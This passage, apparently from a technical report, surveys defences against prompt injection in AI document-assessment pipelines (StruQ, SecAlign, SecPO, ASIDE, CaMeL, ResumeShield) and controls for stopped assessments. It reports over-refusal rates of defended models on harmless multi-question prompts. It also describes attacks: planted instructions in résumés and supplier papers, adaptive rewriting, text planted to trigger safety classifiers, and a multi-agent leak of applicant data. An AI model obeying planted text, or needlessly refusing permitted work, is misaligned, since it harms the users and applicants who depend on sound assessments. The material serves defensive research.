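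*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, November 2026) found a much smaller benefit from spotlighting. It tested five models on 90 simulated office tasks, such as settling a dispute between a buyer and a seller. Spotlighting lowered the attacks' average success rate only from 17.0% to 15.6%. Repeating the user's request after each piece of outside text worked better, lowering it to 10.4%.

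The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. Most earlier tests planted an instruction to do a different task, whereas many of the new attacks make a false claim about the assigned task. For example, a buyer's evidence gives the authorised refund as $1,074.99, but the seller platform's record shows $899.99. Marking that claim as data doesn't help much, because the model is supposed to use data. A supplier's false statement about its certificate would also get through unless the pipeline checked it against the public register.

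### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also train a model to separate instructions from data. StruQ (structured queries) puts untrusted text in its own type of message and trains the model to follow only instructions outside it. SecAlign shows the model pairs of replies to the same input containing an attack, and trains it to prefer the reply that does the user's task over the one that does the attacker's. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions, typically with the operator above the user and documents at the bottom.

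These methods can look much stronger than they are when they are tested only against attacks that don't adapt. In a test of Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 2.2% of the time. When an attacking program could revise its text up to 800 times, it succeeded on 78.8% of tasks, almost as often as against the undefended model (81.3%).

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, reported those figures and traced part of the weakness to the training formula. Let x be an attacked input and c the same input without the attack. Let g be the reply that does the user's task and b the reply that obeys the attacker. Training adjusts the model's probabilities p, starting from the original model's probabilities p₀, to reduce

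−log σ( β × [ log( p(g|x) / p₀(g|r) ) − log( p(b|x) / p₀(b|r) ) ] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, β is a fixed weight, and r is the input on which the original model is the standard of comparison.

Meta-SecAlign sets r = x. The original model often follows the attacker's instructions on that input, so the new model only has to do somewhat better. SecPO sets a much stricter standard by using r = c, because that input contains no attack and the original model strongly prefers g. Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each.

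The same adaptive attacker succeeded on 7 of the 80 tasks tested (8.8%). This is one of the strongest results for training alone, and the model did about as well as before on ordinary work. But Chen and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and the method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which most commercial providers don't give their customers. A supplier would seldom get 800 attempts at a real assessment, but could practise on a private copy if it knew the assessor used this openly released model.

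Adaptive attackers also did well against a defence built for medical assessment. In *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a model checks planted text against the patient's actual observations. An attacker who rewrote the text after each answer succeeded in 54% to 84% of cases without the defence and 27% to 35% with it. The defence helped substantially but still left far too many wrong answers for an unsupervised system.

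### Changing how the model represents a document

A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally a word has the same embedding in the operator's instructions as in a supplier's paper. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave document text different embeddings. Their software splits the list into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

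The rotation keeps the information in the embedding and consistently marks the word as coming from a document. Planted text can't imitate this mark, because the software applies it according to where the text came from. The researchers then trained the modified models on ordinary tasks, without any examples of attacks.

When the embeddings of the text containing planted instructions were rotated, the instructions' success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks, averaged over six models. On another set it fell only from 45% to 36%, and for Llama 2 7B it rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. When the researchers gave the planted text ordinary embeddings again, one model followed it almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each test was a single exchange.

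ASIDE gives the model a reliable label, but the model still has to learn how to use it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one space with no enforced separation.

### Limiting what the document can influence

CaMeL is designed on the assumption that a document may mislead the model reading it. One model, the planner, receives the user's request but never the document, and writes a short program that sets which tools the system may call and in what order. A second, quarantined model reads the document and returns answers but cannot call tools. As the program runs, other software tracks where each value came from and can block a tool call that uses an untrusted value in a forbidden way.

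For a supplier's paper, the planner might write a program that extracts the certificate number, looks it up in the register and compares the encryption clause with company policy. Planted text could make the quarantined model return the wrong number, but it couldn't remove the lookup from the plan. If the program branches, for example to use a longer checklist for suppliers that handle payment data, planted text could still affect which branch runs.

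Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested systems in which several agents pass work to each other. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. Some attacks still succeeded because one agent's output can become another agent's request. In one demonstration, an instruction planted in a database of job applicants passed through two protected agents as data. A third agent then received it as part of its instructions and sent the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending untrusted values through a separate channel reduced the attack success rate to zero. An assessment pipeline has the same weakness if its router summarises a supplier's paper and includes the summary in a specialist agent's instructions.

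CaMeL can leave most tasks unfinished. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks against it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, but it completed just 13.3% of tasks with no attack present, compared with 95.3% for agents without a defence. Many of the tasks depended on amounts or recipients that the agent had to find in outside text, and CaMeL's rules required such values to come from trusted fields. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the reduction in completed tasks on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the task. A fixed checklist that produces a written judgement should suit CaMeL better than a dispute in which the agent pays out a sum named in the evidence.

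### The zero in the ResumeShield test

ResumeShield appears to settle whether cleaning or separation works better. Barach generated 104 résumés, 72 of them with planted instructions, and measured how often the text changed the screening decision:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Redacting instruction-like phrases | 61.1% |
| Keeping only visible text | 33.3% |
| All three cleaning stages | 16.7% |
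| A marked data block, with no cleaning | 0% |
| Cleaning and a marked data block | 0% |

The screener in this test is a short program (the paper's Algorithm 3), not a language model. It divides the prompt into the operator's instructions, the marked data block and anything left over, and it follows planted instructions only if they are in the leftover part. When the pipeline puts the whole résumé inside the data block, none of it is left over, so no attack can succeed.

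The 16.7% also follows from the design. Text hidden by three of the nine methods survived the visible-text stage, and half of the planted instructions were paraphrases written to avoid the redaction rules. A third of a half is one sixth, or 12 of the 72 résumés. If all the instructions had been paraphrases, the figure would have been about 33%.

Barach acknowledges that the simulated screener is the main weakness and that a real model would sometimes obey text inside the block, but maintains that separation would still beat filtering in practice. The simulation can't support that claim, because it assumes that the block works perfectly. With real models, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order. Marking the text left 15.6% of attacks effective, while a program that detected and removed planted instructions left 6.6%. Their remover was a language model, not a list of rules, so this doesn't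 show that simple filters beat marking in general.

The detector identified 68 of the 72 altered résumés and raised no alarms on the 32 clean ones. The four it missed all contained paraphrased instructions in visible text. Barach argues that an applicant must therefore choose between hiding from the software and hiding from a human reader. This argument is sensible for résumés that somebody will read, but having to make that choice offers little protection where nobody does. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a rate as high as 9% could still produce none in 32 résumés, and real résumés are far more varied.

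### Harmless text that defences reject

False alarms can be a serious problem in defences trained on attacks. In January 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. These are the refusal rates on a general knowledge test:

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
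| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The training probably causes this. Many of its attack examples consist of an unrelated task added after the real one, so a model can learn to treat whatever comes later as an attack. In an assessment, this could affect an operator who puts eight questions in one prompt or several suppliers' papers in a batch. In a test with five questions, Mistral with StruQ was more likely to refuse a question the later it came. Chen and colleagues' finding that SecPO preserves ordinary performance doesn't rule out a similar effect, because standard exams usually present one question at a time.

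Some defences also react to particular words. Li and colleagues tested harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "sudo" (a command that gives a user administrator rights) and "override". The external detectors ProtectAI and Lakera flagged 53.9% and 58.5% of these prompts, compared with 13.8% and 9.1% of ordinary safe prompts. The paper says trained models also show increases of 40 to 50 points, but the largest increase for them in its results on the same comparison is 15.9 points, for Llama 3 with SecAlign.

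The words themselves explain only part of the increase. Removing them lowered ProtectAI's rate by 30.1 points but Lakera's by only 10.9. Two other detectors flagged about 65% of ordinary safe prompts, which would make them useless in most pipelines. Supplier security policies often use words like "override", so an operator should measure false alarms on past submissions before letting a detector reject anything.

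### When a defence drops the evidence

A model can resist a planted instruction without refusing, by ignoring the passage that contains it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,168 tests designed to reveal when this happens. In one test, the researchers insert a question about Stanford into a document and ask the model to list every university the document names. A model that obeys the planted text answers the question, one that treats the text as data includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores the text leaves Stanford out.

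No model or defence did well on both security, which the researchers define as not obeying the text, and fidelity, which they define as not ignoring it. SecAlign reached 99.3% security on two Llama models, but only 71.0% and 73.9% fidelity. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8% on security and 96.5% on fidelity. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% on security and 67.7% on fidelity.

An assessor often needs the suspicious passage, either because it is a genuine rule in a policy or because it proves that someone tried to manipulate the result. Hermon and colleagues express the choice as a threshold. If α is the probability that a passage is an attack, a system should drop the passage when

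α > F / (F + S)

where F is the cost of losing a genuine passage and S the cost of obeying an attack. If wrongly approving a supplier costs €9,000 and losing a genuine clause costs €1,000, the system should drop anything with more than a 10% chance of being an attack. The calculation leaves out the option of asking a person, which may be cheaper than either mistake.

More training can reduce how often a model ignores text it should process. The researchers trained a SecAlign model to prefer processing planted text as data over ignoring it. On editing tasks, which this training did not include, the model ignored the planted text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it less than 1% of the time.

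Their two main scores do not penalize refusals. A refusal neither obeys the planted text nor counts as ignoring it, so a model that refused every request would score 100% on both. The share of replies that handled the text as data is a safer measure. For Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, that share was 39.6%. Another 24.7% of replies ignored the text, and the remaining 35.7% matched neither expected answer. This last group includes refusals, wrong counts, off-topic replies and answers to the planted question, none of which would be a sound assessment.

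### Did the task get finished?

A defence can also prevent an attack by stopping the work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences published up to October 2025. All of them aimed to protect integrity and none to protect availability. Eight of the defences reject the whole run when they detect planted text. A supplier could avoid assessment under such a defence by including text that looks like an attack.

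Zhang and colleagues' November 2026 test is more useful here because it records whether the agent completed the user's task as well as whether the attack succeeded. An agent can do both, for instance by resolving a dispute but paying too much. If it completed a share T of attacked tasks and the attack succeeded in a share A, then at least T − A were completed without the harm. The last column gives this minimum:

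| Defence | Attack succeeded | Completed, nothing planted | Completed, text planted | Completed without the harm, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% | 70.2% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% | 79.0% |
| DRIFT, removal of planted text only | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| DRIFT, removal and checks on the plan | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
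| Progent, limits on tool calls | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% | 49.6% |
| ARGUS, evidence required for actions | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% | 60.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% | 12.6% |

CaMeL clearly had the lowest attack success rate, but it ranked last on tasks finished without tampering, where removing the planted text ranked first. Removal cut the success rate of text that told the agent what to aim for to 2.4%, but false claims about the current facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time. These attacks tried to change a decision rather than prevent one, so the unfinished tasks were a side effect.

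Chen and colleagues likewise measured how often models completed the user's task during attacks, using one benchmark of 1,838 cases. The undefended model completed the task in 65.8% of cases and the SecPO model in 74.5%. The attacks' success rate fell from 50.8% to 7.6% with SecPO. In one case, the SecPO model gave the correct diagnosis despite planted instructions to give a plausible but wrong one.

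Counting only refusals would miss most of the tasks that models fail to complete under attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, no model refused more than 1.0% of the time under attack, but GPT-4o mini's completion rate fell from 77.5% to 62.6%, as judged by another model. Completion rates alone can also mislead. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs but often carried out the planted instructions as well. A test of an assessor should therefore count valid verdicts that match the verdict on a clean copy of the same document.

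### Why separation doesn't prevent a classifier stop

All these separation methods aim to keep the model from obeying instructions in a document. They don't change how a safety classifier reacts to the document's subject. If the classifier evaluates everything the model reads, as Anthropic's does on its most capable public models, a passage about weapons can still trigger it even inside a marked data block.

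Training the assessor does not change a separate classifier, and neither does ASIDE, which applies its rotation inside the assessor. CaMeL keeps the document away from the planner, but its quarantined model still has to read the document, and a classifier can end the call to that model.

Suppose that 100 suppliers plant text, and that 30 assessments stop because the model obeys and 20 because a classifier reacts. A method that prevents 90% of the obedience reduces the total from 50 to 23. In general, if obedience stops a share o of assessments, a classifier stops a different share c, and the method prevents a fraction s of the obedience, the share lost is

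(1 − s) × o + c

Even with perfect separation (s = 1), c remains. A determined supplier could also respond to better separation by using forbidden subjects instead of instructions, which would raise c.

Providers have good reason to keep examining text that is labelled as a document under assessment. A provider could design a classifier that is more lenient with such text, but someone seeking help with a weapon could then put the request in a document and ask the model to assess it.

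Input cleaning can sometimes work where separating instructions from data can't, because it removes passages before they can trigger a classifier. Stripping comments would have removed the weapons text from the Hades files before any model processed it. Removing the alarming passages from a penetration test report doesn't work, because they are the evidence the assessor needs.

No one appears to have published a test of these separation methods against text designed to trigger a provider's classifier. JFrog's malicious file is the closest evidence that such text can stop a current system, but JFrog didn't test it with and without separation. The limit is therefore an inference from how the parts work, and it assumes the classifier ignores the labels.

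CaMeL could still reduce the damage from a classifier stop. If the planner has already written all eight required checks into its program, and the program continues after an error, a stop while the quarantined model is reading the encryption clause means the system loses that answer but can still look up the certificate. But if the quarantined model reads the whole paper in one call, the system could lose the certificate number too.

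## Designing a pipeline that notices and survives a stopped assessment

Neither cleaning nor separation can prevent every stop, so a pipeline also needs controls that keep the other checks running and show when one is missing. The table lists these controls in processing order. Most are based on engineering judgement, and nobody appears to have tested a pipeline that has all of them.

| Control | Failure it answers | Basis |
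|---|---|---|
| Store and hash the original file | Only a cleaned or altered copy survives | Judgement |
| Run fixed checks that no model output can skip | A stop at the router prevents every check | Judgement, though fixed signals have exposed a real malicious package |
| Give each document its own context | One document changes or stops the assessment of others | Experiments have shown the harm from shared prompts |
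| Accept only a complete, valid verdict | The program takes an empty or partial reply for a clean result | Judgement, based on replies that providers document |
| Record every other ending as "assessment incomplete" | Silence becomes a pass | Judgement |
| Retry on another model, or without a model | One classifier blocks a legitimate document | Partly tested, on benchmarks and one malicious file |
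| Send the rest to a person | No automatic method produces a verdict | Judgement |
| Reconcile documents received with verdicts recorded | A document disappears between two steps | Judgement |
| Alert on refusal rates | Stops increase without causing errors | Providers' and practitioners' advice |
| Submit known test documents regularly | A change in the code or at the provider disables a control | Judgement |

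### Before any model call

At intake, the pipeline should save the supplier's file exactly as it arrived, with the sender, the time and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, so changing even one byte almost certainly changes the code. An auditor can later recompute it to confirm the stored file is the one the company received. The pipeline should also save the extracted text and the prompt it sends, since both can differ from the visible page. It must save all of this before calling the model, because a step that waits for the model's answer won't run if the call ends early.

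The pipeline should also mark every required check as incomplete from the start. Unlike the faulty controller shown earlier, this version needs a valid result for every check before it records a pass:

```
save(file, hash(file), sender, time)

for each check in required_checks:
    result[check] = "incomplete"

for each check in fixed_checks:
    result[check] = run(check, file)

for each check in model_checks:
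    reply = ask_model(check, text)       # a new context each time
    if reply ended normally and is_valid(reply):
        result[check] = reply.verdict

if any result is "fail":             record("fail")
else if any is not "pass":           record("assessment incomplete")
else:                                record("pass")
```

If the program saves each result as it goes, a crash halfway through also leaves the remaining checks marked incomplete.

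Fixed checks work best when they don't depend on the model to find their input. For example, if suppliers type their certificate number into the portal, the register lookup can run even when no model can read the paper. In malware screening, Cohen lists signs that exposed JFrog's malicious file without any AI: an installation script in a package that should contain only type definitions, a command that decodes and runs hidden code, and an unexpected dependency on a program called Bun. Socket's report on Hades, quoted by Schneier, adds entropy checks, which look for the randomness typical of disguised code. But no fixed rule can judge whether a supplier's encryption policy is adequate, so these checks limit the damage from a stopped assessment but don't replace the model.

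### One document, one context

Each document should have its own model call, with no history from other documents. This control has the best experimental support, because Yue and Yao measured how often one planted instruction changes the answers to other questions in the same prompt. In their main test, the models didn't flag the attacked prompts as unsafe, even when they ignored the planted instruction, so an operator can't rely on the model for a warning.

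*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a way to compare documents without putting them in one prompt. In its hiring example, a separate model call reads each résumé and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, or gives a score. A later step ranks the candidates from those fields. Applicants can still plant text that inflates their own figures, but they can't discredit anyone else. This claim is based on the design rather than an experiment, and it holds only if the fields can't carry instructions, so they can contain numbers but not free-text summaries that are passed to another model.

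The ranking step also needs a rule for missing scores. If a stopped call leaves a blank and the software sorts blanks to the bottom, the applicant drops off the shortlist without being assessed.

The pipeline can isolate checks further by running each one in a separate call that includes only the relevant pages. An attack quoted on page 40 would then stop only the checks that use page 40. But no call includes the whole paper, so the pipeline may miss a contradiction between two sections.

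One stopped document shouldn't end the whole run either. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, describes how a setting can cause this. By default, a refused test typically scores zero, the same as a test the model attempted and failed. One option turns refusals into errors, but unless the user changes another setting, the first error ends the run. If 0.5% of documents caused refusals, the run would end at about the 200th document on average. With both settings changed, the software records the error and continues, as an assessment pipeline should.

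### What counts as a verdict

Anthropic's sample code for developers handles the unusual stop reasons one by one and treats any other ending as ordinary text. An assessor should instead accept only the normal ending and treat a reply with any other stop reason as incomplete, including stop reasons the provider adds later. This rule also covers replies that stop because they fill the model's context window. Anthropic describes these replies as still valid, but a list of problems that stops there may be missing its last few items.

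A reply that ends normally may still be empty or useless, so the pipeline should require fixed fields, an answer to every question, and a verdict from a short list that includes "cannot assess". It can also require a quotation as evidence and search the stored text for it, which catches invented passages. It should compare the amount of text extracted with the amount sent, since a model can return a valid verdict on just the first eighth of a file. These checks don't show that the verdict is right, because planted text could lead to a false pass supported by a genuine quotation, and that reply would meet all of them.

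Olejnik recommends marking a document "assessment incomplete" if the model call stopped. The record should also list the unfinished check, the model, the stop reason and the number of attempts. The decision about what happens to the document belongs in a separate field. A company may let an existing supplier continue while it investigates, but recording that decision as a pass would hide the missing assessment from the next auditor.

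### Retrying on another model

Resending a refused document to the same model usually fails because the text that triggered the classifier hasn't changed. Clearing the conversation doesn't help either when each document already has its own context. Anthropic advises retrying with a different model, which may have different safeguards, and documents three ways to do it.

The simplest option is server-side fallback, in which Anthropic's server passes a refused request to another model within the same call. The operator can let Anthropic choose the model according to the refusal category, or name up to three models to try in order. For the Fable models, Anthropic currently sends refused cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and refused biology requests to Opus 5. Naming the models is probably better for an assessor, because the assessor can test them on past documents, whereas Anthropic may change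 its choices.

Client-side fallback does the same thing through Anthropic's programming library, and it works on cloud platforms without the server-side version. Developers can also write the retry themselves. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains how to avoid paying twice to store the same prompt for reuse. The credit expires after five minutes, so a retry that waits for a person's approval would usually lose it.

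These options leave several gaps for document assessment:

- Server-side fallback doesn't work in batches, which many high-volume assessors use. A batch item that asks for it returns an error, so the operator has to collect the refused items and resubmit them.
- Only a classifier refusal triggers server-side fallback. A refusal written in prose or a reply cut off at the token limit does not.
- Requests classed as attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no recommended fallback, so the operator has to reword the prompt.
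- If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the original refusal comes back. A burst of refusals can therefore disable the fallback just when the operator needs it most.

If a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so the verdict may be the work of two models. Without streaming, the fallback model starts the answer again. An assessor should normally turn streaming off so that one model writes the whole verdict.

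The fallback model may also refuse. A model from another provider may help because it will have a different filter. In JFrog's test, ChatGPT and DeepSeek read the file that Claude's filter blocked. However, the company needs the right to send its suppliers' papers to a second provider.

### What a weaker model costs

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives early figures from mid-2026. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When its safeguards diverted tasks to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The difference of 5.2 percentage points doesn't cleanly measure how much diversion lowered performance, because the two groups contain different tasks and Fable 5's own results on the diverted tasks couldn't be observed.

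Leaving a refused question unanswered lowers the score much more than having a weaker model answer it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% when the testers counted every refusal as a failure. Correct answers from the weaker model therefore contributed almost 38 points. On the same testers' overall index, the difference was only 0.22 points. A company that assesses mostly laboratory or security reports is likely to see a gap closer to the one on GPQA.

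Benchmark scores don't show how easily someone can deceive the fallback model. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* suggests that misleading comments fool some cheaper models more easily than frontier ones, though the evidence is doubtful, as discussed earlier. If so, a supplier could plant one passage that makes the stronger model refuse and another that misleads the weaker fallback. A pass from a fallback model therefore deserves more scrutiny than usual when the document contains planted text.

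### Letting documents through or holding them

Suppose that a share q of stopped documents should fail, that letting one of these through costs L, and that holding a sound document costs H. Holding is cheaper on average when

q × L > (1 − q) × H

If a wrong approval costs €20,000 and a delay costs €200, the company should hold stopped documents when more than about 1% of them deserve to fail. The company can't take this share from past records, because it depends on the policy. Once suppliers learn that stopped documents are approved, those who expect to fail have a reason to stop the assessment.

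Malware screening has the strongest case for failing closed. One infected package can expose a company's passwords, while holding a package usually delays an update by a few hours, and developers can keep using the last approved version in the meantime. The exception is an urgent security fix, because delaying it leaves a known vulnerability open. In that case, a company could run the new version in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach anything valuable, and have a person examine it first.

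Hiring is different because an employer can harm applicants either by advancing stopped applications or by holding them. Advancing every one to interview rewards people who plant text, and holding one can amount to rejecting it if the employer fills the job in the meantime. It is better to hold the application with a deadline and have a person read it before the shortlist closes. If nobody reads it in time, the employer should extend the deadline or move the applicant to the next stage handled by a person, since the missing assessment is the employer's failure.

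When a compliance assessment stops, a new supplier can wait, because the company hasn't yet given it any data. But suspending an existing supplier over a stopped annual review could interrupt something essential, such as a hospital's deliveries. The company could instead continue the contract for a fixed period, give the supplier no new access, and keep the review marked incomplete. Without an expiry date, this exception would fail open, because the supplier could keep its existing access indefinitely without a completed review.

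### From 50 reviews a day to 350

Failing closed moves the work to people, and the amount can change quickly. Suppose a company receives 10,000 documents a day and 0.5% of the assessments stop. That leaves 50 documents, and at 15 minutes each they take

50 × 15 minutes = 12.5 hours

which two reviewers can manage. Now suppose someone adds 300 documents that deliberately stop the assessment. The queue grows to 350 documents and 87.5 hours, or about 14 reviewers' work. The attacker has increased the number of documents by only 3%, and no unassessed document has got through, but the attack has moved to the reviewers.

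If the company still has only two reviewers, 1,500 unread documents pile up in five days. An honest supplier whose document joins the end of that queue waits another 30 working days. Even a two-minute glance at each of the 350 daily documents would take 11.7 hours, almost all the time available. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. If a reviewer clears the backlog by approving everything, the pipeline fails open even though its policy is to fail closed.

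Falling back to another model reduces human review more reliably when assessments stop by accident than when an attacker stops them. If the second model can assess 80% of the 50 documents whose assessments stopped by accident, 10 still need a person. But if the attacker's text stops both models, the other 300 documents need a person too, for a total of 310 documents and 77.5 hours of review.

The order of the queue matters too. If all 300 deliberate stops come from one account, reviewers can take one document from each sender in turn and finish nearly all the ordinary ones the same day. If the stops come from 300 accounts, one document in seven is ordinary, and 50 reviews in random order would reach about seven ordinary documents. In that case, checking who may open an account helps more than reordering the queue.

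Rate limits can help at intake. A company could let a supplier resubmit once after a stop and then require a human review, which also limits the supplier's chances to refine planted text. The limit should delay further attempts rather than bar the supplier, because someone else may have written the passage that stopped the assessment. The company should set priorities using facts it holds, such as a vacancy's closing date or the data a supplier can reach. If the document's own text sets the priority, its author can call it urgent.

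The 0.5% rate is invented, and a badly configured system could fail far more often. The failure rate in the hireEZ validation was about a quarter. At that rate, 10,000 documents a day would leave about 2,550 to review, which would take almost 640 hours. Timeouts caused most of the hireEZ failures, and Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing them by comparing résumés page by page instead of all at once. An operator should fix such failures before hiring more reviewers.

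### Counts, alerts and test documents

At the end of each day, the company should reconcile the documents it received with the outcomes it recorded:

received = passed + failed + incomplete

The program should match individual document numbers, because totals can agree even when it counts one document twice and loses another. With eight required checks per document, 10,000 documents should produce 80,000 results. But these comparisons alone wouldn't expose the faulty controller described earlier, which recorded a pass for every refusal, so every document had an outcome. The company also needs to confirm that every pass has a valid model reply and the tool results it depends on.

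Refusals need their own alert because they don't appear as errors. Anthropic advises counting refusals and answers from fallback models separately, and alerting on the gap between them. Frichette suggests alerting on sudden increases in refusals and quarantining sessions that refuse repeatedly. If stops are independent and average 50 a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 7 (√50), so a count above 71 would be unusual. An alert at that level would catch 300 deliberate stops but would miss one supplier who stops one assessment. Separate counts by supplier, document type and language would help. So would an alert when refusals fall to zero, because the software may have stopped recording them.

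To check that these safeguards still work, the company could regularly submit a sound paper, a paper with a known defect, and several that make the assessment fail in different ways. Now that Anthropic's reserved string no longer works, developers can feed the controller a saved copy of a refusal, an empty reply or a truncated one. Saved replies won't reveal a change in the provider's format, so some tests still have to go through the live service. If a fault affects 5% of documents at random, there is a 64% chance that it will affect at least one of 20 test documents, and a 95% chance with 60.

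### Planted text as a warning sign

A passage written to manipulate an assessor is evidence about the document, whether or not the manipulation works. Cohen recommends treating such a passage as a warning sign in malware screening, and it would be odd for a company to discard it after a clean verdict. Barach's ResumeShield follows a similar principle, with one part collecting findings for a human reviewer and another preparing the text for the model. The scanner can also return an error code when it finds something serious, so that the intake program holds the document.

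About one in seven of the main detector's flags in the hireEZ study was a false alarm. Most false flags from the visual rules came from decorative text, unusual headers and footers, or fragments of watermarks left by conversion software. Flags raised by both detectors were far more reliable, so an employer has better grounds to question an applicant when two different methods agree, although their agreement doesn't show who hid the text.

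Barach also regards a false alarm against a real candidate as a harm, and designed the risk score so that weak signals alone could not push a document to the top of the scale. The formula only slows this down. Each finding after the strongest moves the score r to

r + w × (1 − r) / 2

where w is the finding's weight. If every finding has a weight of 0.2, the eleventh raises the score above 0.70, the threshold for the label "malicious". A harmless document with many small oddities could therefore get the same label as an obvious attack.

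A third party may also have altered the file. ICML's organisers put hidden instructions into every paper they received, and a recruitment agency might add keywords to a candidate's résumé without asking. An employer that finds hidden text should show the applicant the passage and ask for the applicant's own copy of the file. If the two files have different hashes, the employer can compare them to find what changed, although re-saving a file can itself change the hash. A clean copy supports the explanation that someone else added the text but doesn't prove it, because an applicant who planted the text could send one too.

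The response to a warning sign should depend on what the sign can establish. A software company can block a package that contains a planted passage about weapons without knowing who wrote the passage. It should block only that version, not everything from the developer, because worms such as Shai-Hulud publish infected packages under innocent developers' names. Automatically rejecting a job applicant or supplier would punish whoever is named on the document, whether or not they planted the passage, so a human should hear their explanation before the company decides.
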